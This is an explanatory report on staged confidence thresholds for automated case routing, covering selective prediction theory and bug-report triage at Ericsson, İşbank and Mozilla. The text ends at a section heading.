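# Staged confidence thresholds for automated decisions: acting only when confident and trying again with more information

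## What a staged confidence threshold is

A staged confidence threshold is a rule for deciding which cases a computer may handle without a person. A model scores each case when it arrives, and the system acts only if the score is high enough. It leaves the other cases alone and scores them again after somebody adds information. The rule suits cases that start with little information and gain more over hours or days, such as fault reports or hospital patients' records.

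Suppose a tester at a company that builds mobile networks reports that calls drop at one site after a software upgrade, and attaches the logs. About twenty departments could be responsible. A program reads the report's text, and its best guess is the radio department, with a confidence score of 0.55. The company lets the program route a report on its own only at 0.8 or above, so the report stays in the queue. An engineer then opens the logs, which the program cannot read, and adds a note that the first errors come from the radio unit. The program scores the report again with the note included. The radio department now gets 0.91, so the program sends the report there. If the score had stayed below 0.8, a coordinator would have chosen the department.

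The scores are made up, but the daily routine is the one that *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes at the telecommunications company Ericsson. The second scoring is one engineer's proposal, and the study does not report that anyone built it.

### The terms

The program in the example is a classifier, a model that gives each case one label from a fixed list (here, the department). Its confidence score estimates how likely its answer is to be right. A classifier usually computes a probability for every label, and the traditional confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) treats this score as the baseline.

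The threshold is the confidence score at or above which the system acts without a person. Below it, the system abstains. Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for prediction by a model that may abstain. A system can keep an answer even when it abstains from acting on it. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) identify molecules from mass spectra in *When should we trust the annotation?* and keep each rejected identification as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can look at separately.

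In the first attempt, the system scores each case when it arrives. The cases it abstains on are the leftover cases, and in the second attempt the system scores them again with the added information. Any case it never acts on goes to the fallback, usually a person.

"Abstention" can also mean training a model to pick "I don't know" as one of its answers, and *GLiDE* (2026) uses the word only in that sense. With a threshold, the model always answers and the operator decides afterwards which answers to use, so the operator can move the threshold without retraining the model. A system can also combine the two by accepting "I don't know" when the model picks it and applying the threshold to the remaining answers.

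### A hundred reports at two thresholds

Two numbers describe how a threshold performs. Coverage is the share of all cases on which the system acts. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases only:

coverage = cases acted on ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong actions ÷ cases acted on

Suppose 100 fault reports arrive, and a coordinator later determines the right department for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the program uses only five different scores.

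| Confidence score | Reports | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the program routes 20 of the 100 reports and gets one wrong, so coverage is 20% and selective risk is 1 in 20, or 5%. At a threshold of 0.7, it routes 60 reports and gets 9 wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 15%. Without a threshold, it would route all 100 and get 29 wrong.

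Neither number means much alone. The 80 reports that the program leaves in the queue at 0.9 do not enter the selective risk at all, so a system that acts on almost nothing can have an excellent error rate. (If it acts on nothing, selective risk is undefined.)

The scores in the table are calibrated, which means that 95% of the reports with a score of 0.95 are right, and likewise for the other scores. Real scores are often not this well calibrated, and then a higher threshold may not help. Suppose five of the top 20 reports were wrong instead of one. The selective risk would then be 25% at a threshold of 0.9, against about 22% at 0.7. The higher threshold would decide fewer reports and get a larger share of them wrong, because the program would make errors more often on its top 20 reports than on those scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

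### Chow's rule for a single attempt

Which threshold is right depends on what mistakes cost. Let a correct action cost nothing, a wrong action cost e, and the fallback cost h. The cost h covers the coordinator's time and also the coordinator's own mistakes, averaged over cases. For a case with calibrated confidence p, acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)e. Abstaining costs h. The system should act whenever acting is no dearer:

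(1 − p)e ≤ h

1 − p ≤ h/e

p ≥ 1 − h/e

The threshold is therefore 1 − h/e. Only the ratio of h to e matters, so a company that cannot put a money value on a misrouted report may still be able to set the threshold by judging that misrouting a report is about five times as bad as routing it by hand. If the fallback is as bad as a mistake, the threshold is 0 and the system should act on everything. The less bad the fallback is compared with a mistake, the closer the threshold gets to 1.

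If a misrouted report wastes 60 minutes and a coordinator needs 12 minutes to route one, the threshold is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The program then acts on 40 of the hundred reports and gets 4 wrong, which wastes 240 minutes. Coordinators spend 720 minutes on the other 60, for a total of 960. With a threshold of either 0.9 or 0.7, the total is 1,020 minutes, although the selective risk is three times as high at 0.7. Routing every report by hand would take 1,200 minutes, and letting the program route them all would waste 1,740.

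*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers the same case, with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.2, and also arrives at a threshold of 0.8. It adds that the rule doesn't need the exact probability. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. A somewhat inaccurate score therefore does no harm near the top of the scale, but the same inaccuracy around 0.8 can lead to the wrong decision.

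The rule goes back to Chow's work on pattern recognition, published in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The later paper shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. In the table, if the scores are calibrated, the 20 reports at 0.95 contain one expected error and the 20 at 0.85 contain three, so a threshold of 0.8 lets through four expected errors. This can be calculated without checking any reports. But Chow's solutions assume that the underlying probabilities are fully known, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). A company has only its model's estimates of those probabilities, and needs past cases with known answers to find out how good the estimates are.

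The derivation also assumes that every abstention carries a fixed loss h. That holds when every abstention goes straight to the fallback. If a second attempt follows, some of those cases never reach the fallback, so the first threshold needs a different calculation.

### Limits in place of costs

Many organisations find it easier to specify an acceptable error rate than to specify e and h. El-Yaniv and Wiener framed the problem this way. They adopted the term selective classification, defined coverage and risk as above, and asked which combinations of the two a learning system can achieve. In their example, the system should take a limit of 2% errors as an input and return a classifier that stays within it with as much coverage as possible. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, now a common way to compare such systems.

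Their own theorems concern a special case, in which some rule in the set available to the learner labels every case correctly. Even then, guaranteeing no errors can require a system to abstain on everything, as they showed with data constructed for linear classifiers. They also found that acting only where all the rules in that set that fit the training data agree is a better way to achieve zero errors than applying a threshold to a score. Fault reports hardly fit this special case, since two reports with similar wording can have different causes. The results are therefore more a warning against demanding zero errors than a reason to give up thresholds.

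Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three ways of stating the problem: minimise total cost, maximise coverage under a limit on selective risk, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a minimum. They proved that the best strategy has the same form in each. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and acts if that loss is below a cut-off. In the example of the hundred reports, a manager would get a threshold of 0.8 by setting the costs at 12 and 60 minutes, by allowing at most 10% errors, or by requiring at least 40% coverage.

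A system can keep its error rate to 10% with a threshold below 0.9, because the threshold applies to the least certain case on which the system still acts, while selective risk is an average over all the cases on which it acts, including the very safe ones. In the table, a threshold of 0.8 gives 10% errors, and raising it to 0.9 would halve coverage to reach 5%. The formula in Franc and colleagues' proof implies more generally that the chance of error the best rule tolerates in its marginal case is never below the target for the average.

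Their result can require choosing cases at random when many share a score. Suppose the error rate is limited to 12.5%. A threshold of 0.8 gives 10% and a threshold of 0.7 gives 15%, and no threshold gives a rate in between. The best strategy is to act on every report above 0.8 and on a random 40% of those at 0.75, which makes 48 reports with 6 expected errors. When scores vary continuously, hardly any cases sit exactly at the cut-off, so random selection is unnecessary.

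### What happens after the system abstains

This theory does not determine what happens to a leftover case. Rabanser lists three options: sending it to a human expert, sending it to a more powerful model, or collecting more data. Systems of all three kinds have a threshold and a queue of leftover cases, and they look much alike from outside. A staged confidence threshold is the third kind, which collects more information and tries again. The rest of this report is about that design. The other two matter here mainly because evidence about them does not carry over to it.

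A second attempt with a stronger model still uses the same information. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test of this design on 1,218 prompts, in which the prompts a small model answered least confidently were passed unchanged to the larger Gemma 4 31B-it. The larger model was less accurate on this task (0.875 against 0.927). It was right where the small model was wrong on only 37 prompts, so even a perfect choice of which prompts to pass on could not have raised accuracy above about 0.957. With a related model trained on the full data, passing on a tenth of the prompts lowered accuracy from 0.941 to 0.929. A model that was stronger on the task would do better, but even it could not read a fact missing from the input, which was the whole difficulty in the fault report.

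Research on "learning to defer" mostly considers systems that hand a case straight to a person when they abstain. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes this research from related work by what happens after abstention: the case usually goes to a human expert, whose performance the method explicitly models. *READY or Not* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents in companies, which either finish a task or escalate it. In both approaches, the person's decision is final. *READY or Not* models the outcome and cost of human review, then chooses the cheapest oversight policy under which people and machine together meet a reliability target.

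*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which asking an expert for information works much better than handing over the decision. There are four possible labels, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which is correct. The model sees one fact and the expert sees the other. Each can rule out two labels but must guess between the remaining two, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them gets above 50%. If the expert gives the model the fact instead of a verdict, the model is right every time. Real coordinators in a fault queue can read both the report and the note, so handing over to them isn't limited to 50% accuracy. But they too can contribute a fact without taking over the decision. In the paper's experiments, asking did better than handing over when the experts supplied more than a prediction.

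Trying again with more information is a fairly old design. In *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012), each stage either classifies a case or passes it on for further measurements, for instance by a slower and more expensive scanner. In its two-sensor example, only half the cases needed the second sensor, and the error was no higher than when every case used both. Abstaining in that design triggers an extra measurement that somebody has to pay for. The engineer's morning note, by contrast, comes from an existing routine, so the main drawback of waiting for it is delay.

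*DoC* (Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh, 2026) is closer to that situation. It describes a model trained to follow a medical conversation without asking any questions. As the transcript grows, the model repeatedly chooses between naming a diagnosis and waiting. Ge et al. contrast this with most selective prediction, where the model decides once on a fixed input and abstention is final. The model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time on 60 transcribed simulations of emergency care and 51.2% of the time on 69 conversations from history-taking examinations. Because the model learned when to commit and had no fixed threshold, these results support deciding again as information arrives, but they provide little evidence about using thresholds to do so. The model could also revise a diagnosis later in the conversation, whereas a misrouted fault report has already gone to another department.

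Of the hundred reports, the program routes 40 at a threshold of 0.8 and leaves 60. Suppose the morning notes lift 20 of those 60 above the threshold, and the program sends 2 of the 20 to the wrong department. Over both attempts, it has acted on 60 reports with 6 errors, which is 60% coverage at a selective risk of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 on arrival would have reached the same coverage at a selective risk of 15%. The whole gain comes from the notes. If they had not changed the scores, the second attempt would have routed nothing, and the coordinator would have had to wait until morning for 60 reports that could have been handed over the night before.

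## One threshold in practice: fault reports at Ericsson, İşbank and Mozilla

Ericsson's routing program, Trouble Report Routing (TRR), handles fault reports about the company's 4G and 5G systems. Thousands of engineers in several countries develop these systems, which consist of more than twenty modules, stacked from applications at the top, through traffic control, to radio at the bottom. The modules correspond to the departments in the earlier example. The largest has more than 1,000 engineers.

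People still route most reports. Early each morning, engineers from every module go through the new reports, usually for less than an hour. These pre-screeners take the reports that belong to their own module and add notes to others, for example after looking at the logs. At 10:30 the coordinators, among Ericsson's most senior engineers, meet to assign the reports that nobody has taken. The company estimates that three coordinators spend two minutes on each assignment.

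### From recommendations to automatic routing

Research on the program began in 2011. The researchers tested prototypes on about 50,000 reports from five projects at two companies, and in 2017 Ericsson gave a developer two months to turn the work into a product. According to Borg and colleagues, the company preferred a simple model, logistic regression, to the combinations of models in the research because it was easier to maintain and the others were not much more accurate. TRR uses the words of the description and fields such as the report's severity and the site that submitted it, but not attached logs.

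At first TRR only made recommendations. It attached a note to every report that listed the most likely modules, adding them until their confidence scores totalled at least 80%. If the scores were 50%, 20%, 12%, 9% and 9%, the note listed the first three modules. Ericsson collected data on these notes for about a year. TRR was right for roughly 50% of reports, compared with 75 to 78% for the manual process. In the summer of 2018 a line manager threatened to shut the project down unless TRR reached 70% by November. The developers got it to about 65%, and the project went on hold.

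TRR was already accurate for one module. At a two-day workshop at the end of 2018, that module's representatives and the developers agreed that TRR should route only the reports on which it was particularly confident, instead of trying to route them all. The developers' evaluations had shown that confident predictions were right more often. The module's contact person also offered to deal with the first few mistakes himself. On 10 April 2019, TRR routed its first report without human involvement. Three modules took part at the start, and three more joined the same month.

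The extent of the rollout after that is less clear. In the finished study, Borg and colleagues write that TRR covered all 4G and 5G modules by the end of 2019. But in their study plan, published in 2021, they reported that nine of 19 teams had opted in to automatic routing and the other ten received only recommendations. Coverage at Ericsson may therefore depend on which modules took part as well as on the thresholds.

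### A threshold for each module

Ericsson can set a separate threshold for each module that receives reports. Staff in many modules wanted TRR to send them reports only at 98 or 99% confidence. A line manager in one of the high-level modules said that about 50% was good enough, which surprised her colleagues. Her module was the default destination for reports that nobody could place, so she compared TRR's mistakes with the reports she would have received anyway.

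Chow's rule shows how both preferences could be reasonable. The same manager estimated that a misrouted report wastes 5 to 10 hours of work. Take 5 hours, or 300 minutes, as e, the time lost to a mistake. A manual assignment takes three engineers two minutes each, so if the coordinators never made mistakes, h, the time lost to the fallback, would be 6 minutes. The threshold would then be 1 − 6/300 = 0.98, the high threshold requested for some modules. But the coordinators misroute about a quarter of reports, which adds an average of 75 minutes to h and lowers the threshold to 1 − 81/300 = 0.73. For a module that receives an unusually large share of the coordinators' mistakes, it could easily fall to 0.5.

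This calculation leaves out the harm from delay and assumes calibrated scores, so it can't be used to work out what Ericsson's thresholds should have been. But it does show how much the choice of threshold depends on counting human mistakes. A manager who compares the program with a perfect coordinator will ask for a much higher threshold than one who compares it with the real coordinators.

Ericsson also uses predictions that fall below the threshold. A module's engineers can choose to receive an email when TRR gives their module a score of around 50%, so that they can look at the report before the morning meeting. The manager who had asked for this feature called it a large improvement.

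In the summer of 2020 the developers lowered the thresholds. Ericsson was also rolling out many 5G systems at the time, and the number of reports routed by TRR more than tripled. The study doesn't give the thresholds before or after the change, or the final threshold for each module.

### Coverage and accuracy

Borg and colleagues found that, on average, TRR has a coverage of about 30% and is right on about 75% of the reports it routes, a selective risk of 25%. Monthly coverage has ranged from 20 to 35% since 2020, and monthly accuracy on the routed reports has stayed between 75 and 80% since summer 2020.

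This is close to the manual process's 75 to 78%, but the two figures don't cover the same reports. The manual figure dates from when people routed every report, while TRR's covers only the reports on which it is most confident. Coordinators may well be right more than 78% of the time on those reports.

The definition of a right answer also favours TRR. Borg and colleagues count a routing as right if the module that received the report also resolved it, which is what TRR learned to predict from past reports. Coordinators instead choose the module that should start the investigation. If a simulator seems to be at fault, somebody must first rule out a fault in the product before the simulator team gets the report. A coordinator is therefore right to send the report to the product team, but this counts as an error if the simulator team ends up resolving the fault. If Ericsson calculated the manual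 figure of 75 to 78% in the same way, it understates how well the coordinators did.

TRR's confidence scores are probably too high. For 29% of reports, its first choice had a score above 95%. If those scores were calibrated, fewer than one in twenty of those choices would be wrong, but TRR was wrong about a quarter of the reports it routed. The high-scoring reports and the routed reports are similar in number but not identical, because a module with a 50% threshold accepts much lower scores and one with a 99% threshold rejects a score of 96%. Low thresholds don't seem to explain the errors, though, since the module whose manager accepted a 50% threshold had monthly accuracy between 75 and 100%, which was better than average. The study doesn't report TRR's accuracy at each level of confidence, which would show whether the scores are too high.

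The paper reports two different figures for TRR's accuracy over all its predictions, including those it didn't act on. In the monthly results, accuracy fluctuates around 50% from the summer of 2020 on, but in the conclusions it is about 62.5%. The 2024 journal version repeats both figures without explaining the difference. Since 62.5 is halfway between 50 and 75, somebody may have averaged the accuracy over all predictions with the accuracy over the routed ones, but this is a guess. The 50% figure is safer to use because the monthly data support it.

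The difference matters for a second attempt because it affects how often TRR's first choice is right on the reports it leaves unrouted. Out of 100 reports, TRR routes 30 and gets 22.5 of them right. If its first choice is right on 50 of the 100 overall, it is right on 27.5 of the 70 unrouted reports, or 39%. If it is right on 62.5 overall, it is right on 40 of the 70, or 57%.

The length of the study is also uncertain. Borg and colleagues say their data cover 21 months, but the dates they give, 10 April 2019 to 28 February 2022, are almost 35 months apart. The journal version has the same mismatch. Their 2021 plan was to collect two and a half years of data from the same starting date. A 21-month period ending on the date they give would have started around the beginning of June 2020, when Ericsson was scaling up the routing, so the shorter figure may describe only the later part of the data.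 If the averages include the first year, they mix a small trial with normal operation.

### The estimate of 21% faster resolution

Borg and colleagues also estimated that reports routed by TRR took 21% less time from submission to a finished fix than reports routed by people. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading because TRR routes the reports on which it is confident, and clearly written reports about familiar faults are probably quicker to fix however they are routed.

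To deal with this, they drew a graph of what influences what, including the quality of a report, its difficulty and its priority. They then used software to work out which variables they had to hold constant. Given their graph, the answer was only one, the model's uncertainty about its prediction. They fitted this equation:

log(handling time) = a + b × uncertainty + c × (1 if TRR routed the report, 0 if a person did) + random variation

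The 21% comes from c, which is supposed to be the difference between a report routed by TRR and one routed by a person when TRR was equally uncertain about both.

But uncertainty largely determines whether TRR or a person routes a report. With one fixed threshold, TRR would route every report above it and people would route every report below it, so two reports with the same score would never be split between TRR and a person. The equation would still produce a number for c, but only by extending a line from the uncertain reports to the confident ones.

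Suppose people route the reports with scores of 0.3 and 0.6, which take 10 and 9.7 days on average. TRR routes those with a score of 0.95, which take 7 days because they describe familiar faults, and would take 7 days even if a person routed them. A line through the first two groups predicts about 9.4 days at 0.95, so the equation gives a 25% saving from TRR when there is none.

Ericsson's thresholds differed between modules and changed over time, so TRR probably routed some reports and left others with similar scores to the coordinators. Borg and colleagues cite the changes over time as their reason for treating the choice of router as partly random. But those reports also differ in module or date. At a score of 0.7, TRR would send a report to a module with a threshold of 50% and leave one for a module with a threshold of 98% to the coordinators. If the first module fixes faults faster,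 the equation attributes its speed to TRR. The graph they describe includes neither module nor date. They checked that different starting assumptions for the statistical model hardly changed the result, but this doesn't account for differences in module or date.

TRR probably saves some time. About half of the reports it routed arrived more than eight hours before the next coordinators' meeting. One developer recalled a report opened in North America between 2 and 3 a.m. Swedish time. TRR routed it at 4 a.m., and a team in Asia started on it within an hour. Otherwise, it might have waited until that team's next working day. The manager of the high-level module estimated that TRR saved an average of about 12 hours per report.

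It is unclear whether this adds up to 21%. In Borg and colleagues' graph, automatic routing can save time only by getting a report to a module sooner or by choosing the right module more often. TRR is about as accurate as the coordinators, so most of the saving would have to come from shorter waits. A gain of 12 hours equals 21% only if a report routed by a person typically takes about 57 hours to fix, which is less than two and a half days. Ericsson keeps its handling times secret, but according to the study, unimportant reports can wait for years.

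The evidence that TRR saves time is therefore better than the evidence for any particular percentage. Borg and colleagues ruled out a randomised trial because they couldn't switch TRR off for randomly chosen teams. Leaving a small random share of the high-confidence reports to the coordinators would have been less disruptive and would have allowed a comparison between similar reports.

### Missing analysis and reports that stick

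Engineers on the low-level module in the study were much less happy with TRR than those on the high-level modules. Reports often travel down the stack, and engineers at each layer add their findings before passing the report on. Because TRR predicts which module will eventually solve the problem, it sometimes sent reports straight to the bottom. The engineers there were responsible for fixing the fault but couldn't start without the findings from the layers above.

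These reports count as successes in the accuracy figures. A higher threshold wouldn't prevent the problem, because TRR's prediction of where a report will end up can be both correct and high-confidence. Borg and colleagues suggest instead training TRR to predict which module should start the analysis.

Another problem was that reports sent to the wrong module tended to stay there. A maintenance leader in the low-level module said his engineers could often tell that a fault wasn't theirs but not whose it was. Finding out meant discussing it with several other modules. His colleague had heard other teams argue that the module should look more closely at a report because TRR had assigned it there. Even a supporter of TRR in a high-level module complained that when a machine assigns a report wrongly, there is no person to contact.

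The developers disagreed. They thought reports to the low-level module tended to come back whoever had sent them, and that exempting the module from automatic routing would set a bad example. The module's figures were somewhat worse than the high-level modules', with monthly accuracy between 65 and 85%. TRR also routed a smaller share of its reports, less than 20%. The maintenance leader wanted accuracy of at least 85%. He had been just as dissatisfied with the manual process, which was 75% accurate, so he objected to misrouted reports in general more than to automatic routing.

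The manager of the high-level module estimated that TRR saved her team up to 50 hours a week, while both interviewees from the low-level module said their workload had grown. A company-wide average can hide this difference. Setting a separate threshold for each module partly addresses the problem, because the team that has to deal with the mistakes can ask for fewer of them.

According to its developers, TRR also changed what people write in the reports. Hardly anyone used to comment on a report before it was assigned, but now almost every module adds a short analysis. Engineers who disagreed with TRR's suggestion began to explain why, partly because they feared the coordinators would otherwise follow it. This is the developers' impression, and the study gives no count of the notes. If they are right, TRR's single attempt with a threshold has helped create the information a second attempt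 would need.

### The proposal for a second attempt

The maintenance leader in the low-level module, identified only as LL2, proposed routing in two phases. He had worked at Ericsson for 15 years and was responsible for organising his module's fault reports. Borg and colleagues interviewed him between October 2021 and January 2022 and asked him, like the other interviewees, how TRR could improve.

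He suggested that TRR route a new report immediately only if it is highly confident, and otherwise try again after the pre-screening meeting, using whatever the pre-screeners have added. His main aim was to reduce misrouted reports. He also thought that the pre-screeners deserved more respect, since they know the system and make the best assessments. He preferred that TRR wait for their notes before making any prediction, but accepted immediate routing of very confident cases as an exception that would save work.

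He named no thresholds in his proposal and didn't discuss how the model would learn to use the notes. Borg and colleagues add that he misunderstood when TRR acts, which they take as a sign that Ericsson should have trained its staff better. Neither the 2022 version of the study nor the journal version reports a trial of his idea or includes it in plans for future work, and there appears to be no later published trial. Both versions do propose an unrelated "two-step prediction process", in which TRR would first predict whether a report needs several modules to investigate it, and then choose either the module that should start or the one that should finish.

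Ericsson's daily timetable limits how much time a second attempt could save. The pre-screeners finish in the early morning and the coordinators meet at 10:30. A report that TRR routes between the two meetings saves the coordinators six minutes of work but reaches its module only an hour or two sooner. The largest time savings come from reports that TRR routes at night, in the first attempt. If Ericsson raised the first threshold as the maintenance leader wanted, some of those reports would have to wait until morning. The main argument for his design at Ericsson is therefore that it would avoid mistakes.

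The leftover cases would also be difficult. Pre-screeners take the reports they recognise as their own, so the reports left for the second attempt would be those that no module had claimed.

Ericsson also can't assume that more information will lead to better predictions. Borg and colleagues recount an earlier study of about 10,000 reports from nine modules, in which adding data from logs and alarms did not improve on the standard version of TRR. The line manager of the low-level module, however, believed that TRR would be right 95% of the time if it could read the logs. A pre-screener's note could still help where a raw log didn't, because an engineer has already picked out what matters. Nobody has tested this at Ericsson. TRR currently works from the original description, so it would first have to learn from past reports that include such notes.

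### İşbank: routing everything

The Turkish bank İşbank uses no confidence threshold. Since January 2018, its program IssueTAG has assigned every incoming issue, about 380 a day, to one of 65 teams. Aktas and Yilmaz published an evaluation of the program in 2020, which Borg and colleagues compare with their own. The model was trained on 50,000 issues and uses only the text of each issue. It assigns roughly 15% of issues, or about 57 a day, to the wrong team.

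IssueTAG was slightly less accurate than the people it replaced, but it was faster, and the bank considered the change an improvement. Aktas and Yilmaz found no objections from anyone affected. They attributed this to the staff's belief that everyone would benefit and nobody's job was at risk.

Borg and colleagues explain the contrast with Ericsson mainly by that company's size and the complexity of its products. The difference in the two models' accuracy when they have to answer every time is equally important. İşbank's IssueTAG is right on about 85% of all its cases, and Ericsson's TRR on about 50%. Without a threshold, Ericsson would have misrouted about half of its reports, and misrouted reports are hard to get rid of there. İşbank could route everything because its model was accurate enough across all cases and its staff tolerated the remaining mistakes.

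This doesn't prove that routing everything was the best choice for the bank. Some of the 380 issues a day must have had low scores, and people might have handled those better. Many of the wrongly assigned issues contained screenshots instead of a detailed description, so the program had very little text to work with. It would make sense to hold such issues until somebody has described the problem in words. Aktas and Yilmaz looked into having the model use the screenshots as well as the text. The latest evidence on how IssueTAG performs comes from the two 2020 papers that Borg and colleagues cite.

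### Mozilla: a threshold of 60%

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sorts its bug reports into several hundred categories called components. Volunteers and developers used to do most of this by hand, which took about a week on average. Mozilla's 2019 blog post *Teaching machines to triage Firefox bugs* introduced BugBug, a program that assigns a component when its confidence is at least 60%.

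BugBug's model uses the report's title, its first comment, and its keywords and flags. Mozilla had two decades of sorted reports to train the model on, but people had edited many of them after sorting. The engineers therefore restored each report to its state when filed, so that the model wouldn't train on information it would lack in real use. They also left out components with few reports, so BugBug can never give the right answer for reports that belong in them.

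At the 60% threshold, more than 80% of BugBug's assignments were correct on reports that people had sorted between December 2018 and March 2019. BugBug assigned about 350 reports in the first weeks after its launch at the end of February. Mozilla doesn't say how many reports BugBug abstained on, so its coverage is unknown.

| | Ericsson (TRR) | İşbank (IssueTAG) | Mozilla (BugBug, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
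| Possible destinations | More than 20 modules | 65 teams | The larger of 396 components |
| Threshold | Set for each module | None | 60% |
| Coverage | About 30% | 100% | Not published |
| Accuracy when it acts | About 75% | About 85% | Over 80% |
| Fallback | Coordinators | None | Volunteers and developers |

BugBug was more accurate with a threshold of 60% than TRR was, even though many modules needed thresholds of 98 or 99% in TRR. This is possible because the same score can correspond to different accuracy in different models, so it has to be interpreted using each model's past results. With roughly calibrated scores, a threshold of 60% can easily give an average accuracy above 80%. A company that copied Mozilla's 60% for a model like TRR's would get far more mistakes than Mozilla did.

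Mistakes are also easier to correct at Mozilla. Its developer guide, *Triage for Bugzilla*, tells anyone who finds a less serious bug in the wrong component to move it to the one they think is right, or to ask the person responsible. They must also alert the release managers only if the bug is at one of the two highest severity levels. Ericsson's low-level engineers had no such easy way to correct a mistake. Under Chow's rule, less harmful mistakes justify a lower threshold.

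Firefox's developers also use BugBug to decide which automatic tests to run on a change to the code. Debian's copy of *bugbug.py*, a file in Firefox's source code, contains several strategies with different thresholds, including one that runs a test at a confidence of only 0.3. A wrong choice here may just mean running an unnecessary test.

BugBug still sorts bug reports. *BugBot*, Mozilla's public list of its automatic assistant's tasks, includes an active rule that uses machine learning to move reports out of Firefox's "Untriaged" category. Mozilla was still updating the list in December 2025. According to the developer guide, BugBug also checks reports in the "General" category and moves them if its confidence reaches a threshold, which the guide no longer specifies. Volunteers go through the same category by hand. Mozilla wants new reports out of such general categories within a week,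 unless somebody is still gathering information about where they belong.

Those reports are effectively leftover cases, and some of them gain information while they wait. But Mozilla doesn't specify in the guide or the list of rules whether BugBug rescores a report that stays where it is. Even if it does, the model described in 2019 would miss most of what people had added, because it doesn't read any comments after the first. Its answer would change only if somebody edited the title, keywords or flags, or if Mozilla had retrained the model in the meantime. To try again with the new information, the model would have to read later comments as people add them.

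## Deciding whether later information is worth waiting for

Comments that the model doesn't read are only one reason why scoring a case again may achieve nothing. A second attempt helps with a case only if four conditions hold:

- New information about the case arrives.
- The model can read it.
- It changes the model's answer or its confidence.
- It arrives before somebody has settled the case anyway.

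Waiting helps only if new information arrives in time, the program can read it, it changes the confidence score, and nobody has already claimed the report. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A tester who files a report on Friday evening may add nothing until Monday. An engineer may attach a decisive log when the program reads only the report's text. A comment such as "we see this too" may leave the score at 0.55. The pre-screener who writes the most useful note may also claim the report for their own module in the same minute, before the program can use the note.

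A second attempt can help even if the answer stays the same. The engineer's note about the dropped calls didn't change the program's answer, but it raised the program's confidence enough for it to act. A study that measures only accuracy will therefore miss part of the benefit of a second attempt. A new answer doesn't help, however, if its score is still below the threshold.

Suppose that 45 of the 60 reports the program left in the queue at a threshold of 0.8 gain new information before the coordinators meet. Eight of them gain only a log, which the program can't read, and pre-screeners have already claimed 9 of the other 37. A second attempt could help with the remaining 28, and the program routes the 20 whose confidence rises above 0.8. A better model could route 28 at most. To route more, the company would need more notes, earlier notes or a program that reads logs.

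### Where the information comes from

Some information arrives by itself, such as a blood test result from a hospital laboratory or another hour of measurements from a monitoring system. Nobody has to do extra work for the second attempt, and it can often be scheduled because the information arrives at a predictable time.

People add other information, such as the pre-screeners' notes at Ericsson. These notes are valuable because they can contain an expert's judgement, but somebody must have time to write them. An expert who knows enough to write a decisive note can often settle the case themselves.

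The system can also fetch information itself, for example by searching a database of logs. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists alerts, performance measurements and system logs among the data that routing programs use besides written reports. Much of this data already exists when a case arrives, so the second attempt can follow within minutes, but somebody has to build and maintain the connection to each source.

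Since 2017, Microsoft's program DeepTriage has recommended teams to handle incidents (unplanned interruptions of service) in the Azure cloud. Pham, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *DeepTriage* that the first three entries in an incident's discussion contain the information that matters for choosing a team. Later entries mostly deal with the root cause and troubleshooting, so the program ignores them.

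Some of the evidence never reached the incident record because engineers ran their checks on separate debugging systems. Pham and colleagues had begun working with teams to copy such results into the record automatically. Other teams required anyone sending them an incident to fill in a template first. If reports repeatedly lack the same fact, asking for it in the template may be better than waiting for it.

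### Snapshot replay

A company can test these conditions on old cases before it builds anything. In a snapshot replay, it scores past cases on the information that existed at each earlier moment, to see what the system would have done. The steps are:

1. Choose cases that people have since settled, all of them newer than the cases in the model's training data.
2. Choose the moments at which the system would score them, such as on submission and at 8 a.m. the next morning.
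3. Rebuild each case as it stood at each moment. Keep only the text, fields and attachments that existed by then, and use the change history to undo later edits.
4. Score every snapshot, and save the answer and its confidence.
5. Record whether somebody had already settled the case at that moment.
6. Take the leftover cases from the first moment that were still open at the second. Count how many had gained information, how many scores changed and how many rose above the threshold.

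The main mistake is to let later information leak into an earlier snapshot. A bug database normally shows each report in its present state. The report about dropped calls might now have the title "Radio unit restarts after upgrade", because an engineer renamed it after finding the fault. Its department field contains "radio", because the report ended up there. A snapshot with either of these reveals the answer to the program, which will do very well in the replay and much worse on live reports that lack such clues. Mozilla's engineers guarded against this by restoring old bug reports to their state when filed. A replay of a second attempt should likewise use the report as it stood at the time of that attempt.

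Checking timestamps doesn't catch every leak. An engineer who writes "sending this to radio" and then transfers the report leaves a note dated a few seconds before the transfer. If the replay scores the report after each new note, the program will get credit for an answer that somebody had just typed in. Scoring at fixed times and leaving out reports that people have already settled will remove most of these leaks.

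Scoring the later snapshots again without the new information also helps show whether that information caused the improvement. This matters most when the second attempt uses a different model, because the improvement may come from the model instead.

A replay can't show how people would have behaved if the system had been running. Ericsson's developers believe that engineers wrote more notes once TRR began making suggestions. If so, replaying reports from before then would make a second attempt look less useful than it might be now.

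### DeepCT: routing that follows the discussion

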